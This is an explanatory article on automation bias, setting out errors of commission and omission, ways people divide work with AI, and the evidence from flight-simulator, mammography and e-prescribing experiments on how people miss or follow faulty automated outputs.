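# Automation bias in AI use: errors of commission and errors of omission

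## What automation bias is and the ways people use AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself. It arises when a person must check what a machine produces or watch for what it does not report. A pilot may trust a warning message over the gauge beside it, and a programmer may accept code from an AI system after a glance.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on, approves or passes on a wrong output that available evidence contradicts. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice or act on something because the system did not raise it. A spelling checker can lead to both in one letter. It underlines a client's surname and suggests a common word instead, and the writer commits an error of commission by accepting the change although the client's email, with the name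 in it, is open on the screen. Two lines down, the writer has typed "form" for "from". The checker does not underline it because "form" is a word, and the writer commits an error of omission by taking the lack of an underline as proof that the line is correct.

Both terms come from aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran a series of experiments on people using automated aids. Airlines and regulators had been automating the cockpit, largely because so many accidents were traced to human error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka warned that the aids might create new kinds of human error while removing old ones. She defined commission errors as following an automated directive "at the expense of verifying it against other available information", or despite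 contrary signs. Mosier and colleagues' formal definition of automation bias describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement", or mental shortcut, "for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition in full.

The important word there is "replacement". A doctor might study a scan, read a program's suggestion, then look at the scan again and change her mind because of something she sees in it. She has used the program as one source among others, so she has not shown automation bias, even if her new conclusion is wrong.

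### Complacency, over-reliance and omission bias

Complacency, in this field, means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. An operator who has stopped checking the gauges is complacent even if every alarm works and nothing goes wrong during the shift. Automation bias shows up in a decision or a failure to make one. The two overlap considerably, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats them as different manifestations of the same group of phenomena, with attention central to both. The overlap is easiest to see in errors of omission, because people who monitor a system less closely can easily miss a problem it doesn't flag. But someone can make an error of commission while paying full attention, by reading a gauge that contradicts the system and believing the system anyway.

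Over-reliance is a wider term than automation bias. It means following or trusting an AI more than its accuracy on the case warrants. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, also call it misuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, explains that they contrast it with disuse, the neglect of an aid, which false alarms often cause. A traveller who shows a pharmacist a mistranslated sentence in a language she cannot read may well have relied too much on her translation app. But she had nothing to check the sentence against, so she has not made an error of commission in the sense used here. Many writers merge the two terms. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. That definition is good enough for a general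 warning but too loose for counting errors, because it leaves out what the person could have found by looking.

"Omission bias", a term from moral psychology, is the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. Despite the name, it is unrelated to errors of omission in automation bias, because it doesn't depend on a machine or on someone failing to notice something. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave people a story about a tennis player who knows that a salad dressing will make his opponent ill. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he watches the opponent order it and says nothing. Many people judged the recommendation to be worse, even though the intention and result were the same.

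### The AI's fault and the person's error

An AI output can be faulty because it includes false content or leaves out needed content. These faults exist whether or not anyone reads the output, whereas commission and omission are errors made by the person who responds to it.

People can make different numbers of errors even when an automated aid has the same faults. In the flight simulations, the aid gave every participant the same six wrong directives. Skitka found that participants followed 3.92 of them on average, with individual totals ranging from none to six.

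The term "error of omission" can be confusing because people also say that an AI "omits" things. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, when given a particular task, leave out safety-critical findings they would otherwise report. This is missing content, and it becomes an error of omission only if the clinician reading the output fails to find the problem independently. The paper's own result is about the models, and it draws on earlier automation bias research to predict that clinicians will miss such problems. When a program prints "no problems found" and a problem exists, the sentence is wrong content and the unreported problem is missing content, so researchers can record the same mistake as either, depending on what they choose to score.

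The distinction between fault and error matters most when AI systems improve. The catch rate is the share of an AI's faults that a person finds, so the number that get through is the number of faults multiplied by one minus the catch rate. Suppose an older system makes 100 faults a year and its users catch 60% of them, so 40 get through. A newer system makes only 50, but its users have grown used to good output and catch only 30%, so 35 get through. Someone who looked only at the totals would see a slight improvement and miss that the checking had become half as effective.

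### Five modes of use

How a person might find an AI's mistake depends on how the work is divided between them. Engineers have ranked such divisions for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these rankings from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, to the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. These scales measure how much the machine may do alone. To understand missed errors, it helps more to ask what the person can see and where the evidence of a mistake would be. Most current AI use can be divided on that basis into five modes.

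**Monitoring.** The AI monitors a stream of data, or text as someone types it, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The person sees the alerts and can also look at the underlying instruments or text. Even a false alert points to a particular gauge or word, so the person knows what to check. To find a problem that raised no alert, the person has to keep checking everything, as they would without the AI.

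**Advice.** The person sees the AI's answer or recommendation, sometimes with reasons, alongside the case itself, such as a scan, a patient's history or an exam question. To find a mistake, the person has to work through the case far enough to form their own view, or look the matter up elsewhere. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone.

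When people use AI for drafting, it writes a letter, a summary or a legal brief, which they edit and send out under their own name. They see a complete, fluent text, usually without the material behind it. They must trace a statement to a source to find out whether it is false, and they can notice an omission only if they have their own idea of what the document should contain, because nothing in the text marks what is missing.

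**Approval of single actions.** An AI agent carries out steps itself by operating other software, and before some steps, such as running a command or deleting a file, it asks a person for permission. The person sees the proposed action, often as a single line, and chooses yes or no. To judge it, they need to know what the action would do to the system in its present state and whether that serves the goal. They must also remember what they have already approved, since steps that look harmless individually can cause harm in combination. And they see only the steps that the agent submits. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, describes an approver level at which the agent asks only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or comes to a step that requires approval. The paper leaves open the design question of how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals".

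In **end-to-end delegation**, the person states a goal, and the agent carries out all the steps and returns a working program or a finished report. The person mainly sees the result, perhaps with the agent's account of what it did, though a log of the steps may also exist. To find a mistake, they must test the result against the goal with checks the agent did not supply, or read back through the work.

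Reading back through an AI agent's work can take a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company, which makes the Claude models, worked six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most employers, so this figure is not typical of an average office. But it shows that people using AI this way must choose what to read, and Anthropic employees had begun to spend time building tools that make the agents' work visible.

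A mode is a way of working, and one product can support several. In a single day, a programmer might ask a coding assistant for advice, approve its commands one by one, and let it finish a task alone.

### Why an error count needs a baseline

People also make mistakes without AI, so the number of errors they make while using it doesn't show whether it contributed. For example, a proofreader who misses ten errors while using a spelling checker might have missed them anyway. To find out whether the AI contributed, researchers can compare how the same people do on the same items with and without it.

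An early experiment on spelling and grammar software shows why results with an aid should be compared with results without it. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, had students correct the same page, half of them with the software and half without. Students with higher verbal test scores made an average of 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported, while students with lower scores made 12.3 without it and 17 with it. The stronger group therefore did worse by 11 errors and the weaker group by about 5. The aided results alone would have missed this difference and suggested that verbal skill hardly matters. Because the two halves were different students, the experiment compares groups, and testing the same people both ways on matched items, or assigning a large number of people at random, gives a firmer answer.

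If people miss 30% of certain problems when the AI fails to flag them, and 20% of the same problems when they work alone, the AI adds ten percentage points to their rate of errors of omission. Comparing against people working alone also shows the AI's benefits. In the experiment behind *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, medical students worked with correct computer support, with incorrect support and with none. They missed fewer prescribing errors with correct support than with none, and more with incorrect support. Without the no-support condition, we could not tell how much of the gap between correct and incorrect support was help and how much was harm.

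Errors of commission are harder to compare with unaided performance. People cannot follow a wrong directive that no machine has issued, so Skitka reported the commission errors in her first experiment without an unaided comparison. When an AI gives advice on a question, researchers can instead compare against how often people reach the same wrong answer by themselves, since a doctor who accepts a mistaken diagnosis might have made it anyway.

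Another way around the difficulty is to use each person's first answer as the baseline. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, draws on a proposal by Goddard and colleagues to count "negative consultations", cases in which someone was right at first and switched to a wrong answer after seeing the system's output. This isolates the AI's influence well. However, asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is also one of the known ways to reduce over-reliance, so these experiments probably underestimate the rate for a tool that shows its answer immediately.

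### The state of the evidence in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the broadest recent assessment, was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This definition fits errors of commission better than errors of omission, where there may be no output to rely on, but the report covers both. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people acted on the automation's incorrect advice and overlooked problems it failed to flag. For AI, the report cites evidence from decision-making, including medical diagnosis, and from writing with a chatbot, which shifted both the text and the writer's own opinions towards the views the model suggested. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people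 are for the outcome.

The most detailed example that Bengio and colleagues give is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Bengio and colleagues do not report how many errors the AI added. They conclude that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, has accumulated since January 2025. They also point to large gaps in research on AI and human autonomy more generally: outside researchers have little access to records of real use, and few studies follow people over time.

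Measured automation bias also depends on who takes part in the experiments. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers systems that give reasons for their outputs, nine studies showed automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks from their own work. Thirteen studies are too few to be conclusive, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports the bias in experts as well as novices. Still, error rates from participants who have no reason to check the AI's output are a poor guide to how professionals will behave.

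It is less clear whether generative AI makes the bias worse than older automation did. Fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this concern as plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

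## Monitoring with an automated aid: the flight-simulation experiments

Skitka's first experiment tested one of the simplest ways of sharing work with a machine, in which an aid watches the instruments alongside a person. Eighty undergraduates used a flight simulator that NASA had developed to imitate the monitoring and tracking work of an airline crew. In one part of the screen, they used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol of their own aircraft, a continuous task that took most of their attention. In another, a square travelled across a map, and whenever it reached a red or blue triangle they had to press the matching button, as if radioing their position. A third part showed four gauges. If one went into its red zone, they had ten seconds to press its button, but if three did so together, they had to press a reset button instead.

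The last part of the screen displayed the aid, which only half the students had. It announced events and indicated which button to press. The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of them, gave no alert for six, and gave wrong directives for the other six, where the gauges or the map contradicted it. Skitka had told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always accurate. When she asked them afterwards, all 40 remembered that the instruments were accurate.

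Neither group received a prompt on the six silent events, so the groups can be compared directly on these. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them (41%), and unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). Any button press counted as noticing the event, so pressing the wrong button does not explain the aided students' misses. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

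Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The averages show where the difference came from.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 on which it gave no alert | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 | −3.92 |
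| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka gives no separate figure for unaided students on the last six events, but their total implies they got almost all of them right.

Two sentences in her report conflict with these results. One gives the aided students "a 65% accuracy rate" on the silent events, but 2.44 misses out of six means an accuracy rate of 59%. The 65% is probably the share of wrong directives they followed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) correctly reports that they missed 41% of silent events and obeyed 65% of wrong prompts. It is based on an interview with Skitka and on the version of the experiment that she, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999.

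According to the other sentence, the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her own table of correlations shows the opposite. Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of omission (a correlation of −0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1) and of commission (−0.44). Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more of both (0.44 and 0.66). These correlations don't establish that distrust prevents errors, because the students gave their estimates after the trials. Students who checked the aid and caught several of its mistakes would have rated it lower, so the checking may have caused the distrust.

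### Professional pilots

Students working for course credit had little reason to care whether a simulated aircraft reported its position, whereas airline pilots care a good deal about this and have years of practice cross-checking instruments.

Pilots made errors of commission too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the engine alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

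An earlier simulator experiment by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) provides a comparison for errors of commission, which Skitka's could not. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of pilots complied when an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

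In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers with pilots of highly computerised aircraft, the more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. The experimenters also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this attempt, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, this finding came from an after-the-fact analysis, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable.

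When the pilots in that experiment explained their decisions, some "remembered" seeing cues that one would expect in such a situation but that had not been there. This makes it harder to investigate such errors by asking the person involved, because a pilot who wrongly reports having checked may sincerely believe it.

### A second person, an order to check, and a warning

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether adding another person would help catch what one person and the aid both missed. All 144 students had the aid. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other shared responsibility for monitoring and also worked through two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

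The same experiment also tested three sets of instructions. One group was told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and a second group was told that they must. A third group was told to check every directive and was also taught how errors of omission and commission happen and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to each directive on the screen.

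On average, participants missed 1.85 of six silent events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. The second person, the order to check and the "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either type of error. Training about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Participants who received it followed 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those who were required to check but not trained and 3.84 for those who were free to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reported the same pattern in a journal article about the experiment.

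The most surprising of these results is the lack of a clear benefit from a second person. If two people watched independently and each missed 31% of the silent events, the average here, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more. Skitka had anticipated this possibility because people often put in less effort when they share a task. In one experiment she cites, people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. However, her co-pilots also had to do arithmetic, which took their eyes off the gauges, and her experiment cannot separate the effect of this distraction from that of reduced effort. It therefore does not show that a second checker with nothing else to do is useless. With 48 crews of each kind, it also cannot rule out a small benefit.

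The training result is encouraging but modest. Trained participants still followed 43% of the wrong directives, even though they had heard exactly which errors the experimenter was looking for shortly before the test. The effect might not last through a month of routine work. It makes sense that training reduced only errors of commission, since a directive can remind people of the warning, but nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event.

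### Failing to look and discounting what one sees

Someone who follows a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauge, or may have seen that it disagreed and trusted the aid more. The button presses are identical in both cases, but the remedies are different. Someone who didn't look needs a reason to, while someone who saw the disagreement needs a better idea of which source to believe.

To separate them, Skitka ran three further studies where students did not have to look at the gauges. She gave them written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and made sure they understood what each indicated. She then asked what they would do if, for example, the computer were right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%. If people discount gauges in favour of computers, they should do so in these scenarios too.

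The first scenario, given to 70 students, was based on the checklist experiment. After a bang and a smell of smoke, the computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for every combination of the computer's reliability (three levels), the gauges' reliability (three levels) and the distance to an airport (near or far). Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges scored −1. The average was 0.01, so the students had no general preference for the computer. They mostly chose the more reliable source, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

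Individual students did have favourites. Their averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took to mean that some people systematically prefer one source. But the clusters suggest a milder preference, with most students using their favourite only to break ties, when both sources were equally reliable. There were six ties among the 18 choices; the computer was better in six and the gauges were better in six. A student who always followed the better source and broke every tie in favour of the computer would choose the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, an average of exactly +0.33. Breaking every tie in favour of the gauges would give −0.33.

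The other two scenarios tested whether people under uncertainty simply prefer to act, whatever the source of the advice. That preference might also explain the simulator results, because the aid's wrong directives always called for action, while the gauges generally called for doing nothing or for something different. So for half of the students the computer recommended acting and the gauges did not, and for the other half it was the reverse. Sixty-nine students imagined driving home at night with a possibly overheating engine, and 61 imagined supervising a nuclear reactor that might have lost its coolant flow.

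Again, students showed no overall preference for the computer, but they tended to follow whichever source indicated a need for action. In the reactor scenario, about 68% of choices favoured the computer when only it indicated a shutdown, and about 69% favoured the gauges when only they did. The tendency was stronger when failing to shut down might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, it disappeared when stopping meant getting out in an unsafe part of town.

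Some of the students in the simulator may therefore have followed wrong directives because they preferred to act, which has little to do with automation. That preference cannot explain the errors of omission, because it should have led the aided students to respond to more of the events the aid failed to flag, and they responded to fewer than the unaided students did.

Skitka treats acting on the less reliable source as a departure from rationality, which seems too harsh in the reactor scenario. Suppose the reactor is as likely to be overheating as not, a source that is right 80% of the time indicates overheating, and an independent source that is right 90% of the time indicates that all is well. The chance of overheating is then 0.8 × 0.1 divided by (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31%. Most people would want a supervisor to cut off the electricity for a few hours rather than take a 31%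 risk of releasing radioactivity. A real reactor is much less likely to be overheating to begin with, which would lower the figure, but it can still be right to act on the weaker source when wrongly ignoring it would do much more harm than wrongly acting on it.

Her broader conclusion, that the errors in the simulator probably came from a failure to look, is more convincing, because people weighed both pieces of information sensibly when they had them in front of them. The inference is still indirect. Nobody recorded where the students in the simulator were looking, and choosing at leisure on paper is easier than choosing while using a joystick.

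### The case for relying on a mostly correct aid

One could object that these results don't show a bias. A student who followed every prompt from the aid and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88 out of 100. The average student without the aid scored over four points lower, and the aided students scored almost exactly 88 with whatever checking they did. Checking takes attention, and they had little to spare. On this view, the aided students had found a low-effort strategy that worked, and researchers have singled out the dozen events on which it was bound to fail.

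A related complaint is that nobody can say people monitor too little without first working out how much monitoring would be right. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* tries to do this by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. When applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had grown complacent. Moray and Inagaki went further in 2000 and objected to the word "complacency" itself, because the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance in *Complacency*).

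However, the sampling model only partly supports the objection. The best strategy for looking in this model doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. If that is right, an aid's good record is no reason to look less often.

The overall gain in Skitka's experiment settles part of the dispute. If the only options are to have this aid or not to have it, and all errors are equally serious, then students were better off with it. The second condition matters a lot because shutting down a healthy engine is much worse than being late with a radio call. With the aid, students handled about 11 more ordinary events correctly but got about six others wrong, so the benefit would disappear if the errors it introduced were 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary miss.

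The aided students could use both the aid and the gauges. If they had kept their score on the 88 ordinary events and matched the unaided group on the other 12, they would have reached almost 95. This is an upper limit, since watching the gauges that closely might have hurt their performance elsewhere. But Skitka found no sign in the tracking task that relying on the aid had freed up attention. The aided students kept the circle centred no better than the others, rated the work as equally difficult and reported trying just as hard.

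The strongest evidence against the objection is that the gauges were always right. Once a student saw that a gauge contradicted the aid, trusting the gauge was the better choice, however reliable the student thought the aid was. The objection can therefore excuse only students who did not look at the gauges, on the ground that looking was not worth the effort. The students' own estimates make that hard to believe. They thought about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so their errors did not come from overestimating the aid. They expected almost one directive in five to be wrong and could check each one against the gauges on the same screen, yet they still followed about two thirds of the wrong ones.

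The objection holds for the decision to use the aid, and perhaps for some of the errors of omission. Catching the six events that the aid did not announce required watching the gauges continuously for over an hour, and missing a few might be reasonable if it left more attention for other tasks. The objection is much weaker for errors of commission, which one glance at a known place would have prevented. It fails for the pilots, who shut down an engine on evidence that they themselves considered insufficient.

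Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology, make a similar distinction. They define weak automation bias as following a system without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias as following the system despite having seen that evidence. They count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise it as contradictory with reasonable effort. An operator with an impossible workload is not biased under this definition, which answers part of Moray and Inagaki's complaint. They also accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it clearly outperforms people at something they cannot check.

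The students in the simulator mostly seem to have shown the weak kind. Whether the strong kind exists is disputed, because a person who abandons their own judgment for a machine's may have good reason to doubt themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that self-doubt does not make deference rational. Their example is a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this kind of work, but defers to it because it has usually been right.

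The example is persuasive only because the officer knows of a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. Elsewhere, they propose judging whether trust was excessive by whether the resulting decisions were correct, which is less persuasive. Anyone who follows a source that is right 94% of the time will sometimes be wrong without having reasoned badly. Trust should be judged by the evidence the person had or could easily have got, which in Skitka's experiment came from a gauge.

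Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found their best evidence for strong automation bias in a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after studying the stranger's past choices. Some players were advised to cooperate. Among players who had already judged that the stranger was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect. This looks like a preference for computers, which Skitka's students did not show. One difference is that Skitka told her students how reliable each source was, while people who lack that information may have only the label to judge by.

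Research on AI advice has since settled on a standard that does not consider motive. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, and warns that measuring how often people agree with an AI can make over-reliance look like success. By Skitka's figures, aided students responded correctly to 94% of events when the aid was right and followed it on 65% of events when its directive was wrong. Someone who always obeyed the aid would score 100% on both measures, while someone who used the gauges perfectly would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

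## Alerts and prompts in prescribing and mammography

Much hospital software does only part of what Skitka's aid did. It marks things that deserve attention and leaves the rest to the person. A prescribing system shows a warning when a doctor orders a drug that could harm the patient. A program for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, marks areas that look suspicious. If the program marks most problems, its users will come to treat an unmarked image as probably healthy, although the program displays no such message.

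### Cancers without a prompt

In a British trial of the early 2000s, 50 practitioners read 180 mammography cases, once with prompts from a detection program called R2 ImageChecker and once without. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to how many women with cancer, or how many healthy women, they recalled for further tests. Prompts can help on some cases and do harm on others without changing the average.

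*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines how often readers make mistakes when the program does. The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the program had missed, so the researchers assembled 60 new cases. Half were cancers, mostly ones on which the program had failed. Twenty readers from the trial reviewed the cases with prompts, without being told that the program would perform much worse than before. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, so the researchers had 19 other readers review the same cases without prompts to see whether the cases were simply hard.

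| Cases | Correct decisions with prompts | Correct decisions without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a prompt in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with prompts only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no prompt | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with a prompt | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no prompt | 94% | 88% |

Six experienced readers, who now knew where each cancer was, looked at the images again. From their ratings, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When those six cancers were excluded, readers with prompts recalled 33% of the unprompted cancers and readers without prompts recalled 54%.

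That gap of 21 points may still overstate the effect of the missing prompts. The researchers added the second group later, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with prompts also did nine points worse on the cancers that the program had marked correctly, though that difference could easily be chance. If all of it arose because those readers were less inclined to recall anyone, the missing prompts would account for about 12 of the 21 points. But subtracting all nine points may correct too much, because seeing so few prompts could have made those readers less suspicious throughout.

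With prompts available, readers were less likely to recall any unmarked case, whether or not it was a cancer, which suggests that they took the absence of marks as evidence of health. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial had about 20 cancers, of which the program left one or two unmarked, and about 40 healthy cases, of which it left 6 to 11 unmarked. The absence of marks therefore cut the odds of cancer by roughly two thirds, while the presence of marks raised them by less than a fifth, because the program also marked most healthy cases. Readers who had learned this from the trial were right to find an unmarked case reassuring, but they made a mistake if they then searched it less carefully.

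Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader may also have seen an ambiguous spot, noticed that the program had not marked it, and decided that it was harmless. The reader would then have been using the program to judge what a spot is, when its makers had designed it only to help people find spots. The readers' decisions alone cannot show how often each explanation applies.

The program failed to mark two thirds of the cancers correctly, but few readers seem to have noticed. Ten of the 20 readers answered a questionnaire afterwards, and five of those ten rated the prompts as more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

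*The message matters* (2024) summarises later laboratory experiments that found the same pattern. In these experiments, correct prompts reduced misses, but when the program failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place, people missed more cancers than they would have unaided.

### Missing and false alerts in prescribing

The 2017 experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested false alerts as well as missing ones. In it, 120 medical students near the end of their degree each prescribed for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient, which the students were supposed to leave out. For three patients, the system gave a correct alert. For another three, the alerts were off, and the students knew this. For the remaining three, the system gave no alert about the dangerous drug and a false alert about a safe one. The experimenters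 had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them in the standard drug reference built into the system.

| Error | System off | Correct alert | Missing and false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The paper describes the rise from 49.1% to 77.8% as "28.7% more" errors, but the difference is 28.7 percentage points. In relative terms, students prescribed the dangerous drug 58% more often than when the system was off.

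Even so, the alerts could do more good than harm. A correct alert prevented about 41 dangerous prescriptions per 100 patients, and a missing one added about 29. If those rates held in practice, a system would reduce dangerous prescriptions as long as it caught more than about 41% of them. This calculation leaves out patients who go without a drug they need because of a false alert. The missing alerts also may not account for all 29 extra errors, because every list with a missing alert also had a false one, which may have drawn the students' attention to the wrong drug.

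There is good evidence that students checked a dangerous drug less often when the system was on but did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used computer logs to see which drug reference entries the students had opened, excluding scenarios in which the experimenters had interrupted them. Students opened the entry for the dangerous drug 47% of the time with the system off, but 15% of the time with the system on and no alert for that drug. They opened the entry for the falsely flagged drug 49% of the time, so they were still checking, but mostly where the alert pointed.

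A correct alert could have the same effect. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes a hypothetical radiologist whose AI system flags a real tumour in one breast. She confirms it, stops searching, and misses a suspicious cluster of calcium specks in the other breast.

Even students who opened the entry for the dangerous drug often prescribed it. When the alert was missing, 46% of them did so, compared with 83% of those who did not open the entry. With the system off, the figures were 35% and 57%. Had the students opened the entry only 15% of the time but otherwise performed as they did with the system off, they would have prescribed the dangerous drug in about 54% of cases. The actual figure was 77%, up from 47% with the system off, so the drop in look-ups explains roughly seven of the 30 additional points. The remaining 23 or so points are too many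 to ignore, although the estimate is loose because the students who still looked may have differed from those who stopped.

Lyell and colleagues attribute part of that remainder to "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people have the contradicting information on the screen but do not take it in. This complicates the explanation for the flight simulator errors, which seemed to come mainly from failing to look. Checking a gauge only requires seeing whether it is in its red zone, but spotting a danger on a page about a drug requires connecting a line on the page with something in the patient's history. A student who assumes that the system has already made that connection may read the page without making it.

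### Compliance and reliance

Research on the psychology of alarms distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm, compliance and reliance, in terms that go back to work by the engineer Joachim Meyer. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, which can produce an error of commission if the alarm is false. Reliance, in this narrower sense, means not acting when the alarm is silent, which can produce an error of omission if the alarm has missed something.

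In principle, how readily people act on an alarm should depend on its positive predictive value, which is how often it is right when it sounds. How safely they can ignore the instruments while it is silent depends on its negative predictive value, which is how often it is right when it stays silent. False alarms lower the positive predictive value and should make people slow to respond, while misses lower the negative predictive value and should make people watch the instruments themselves.

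Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 students who kept a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 rounds. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 rounds when the gauge stayed in range. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

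Misses did not affect compliance. Students whose alarm missed most failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it did sound, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm (0.41). Students with the false-alarm system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they went along with only 35% of the false alarms. Misses did reduce reliance. Students overlooked just 5% of the failures their alarm missed, but watching the gauge so closely made them worse at centring the target.

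Contrary to one of the theory's predictions, students whose alarm gave many false alarms kept watching the gauge even when the alarm was silent. That alarm never missed a failure, so they could have safely ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Their tracking was worse than that of students with no alarm.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found the same imbalance with alarms that both raised false alarms and missed threats. Sixty students searched blurred images for a digit after seeing a red light for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". When 95% of the red lights were right, students gave weight to the green ones. When only 75% of the red lights were right, students gave no weight to the green ones, although 90% of the green lights were right in both cases. The accuracy of the green lights had no effect on how students responded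 to red.

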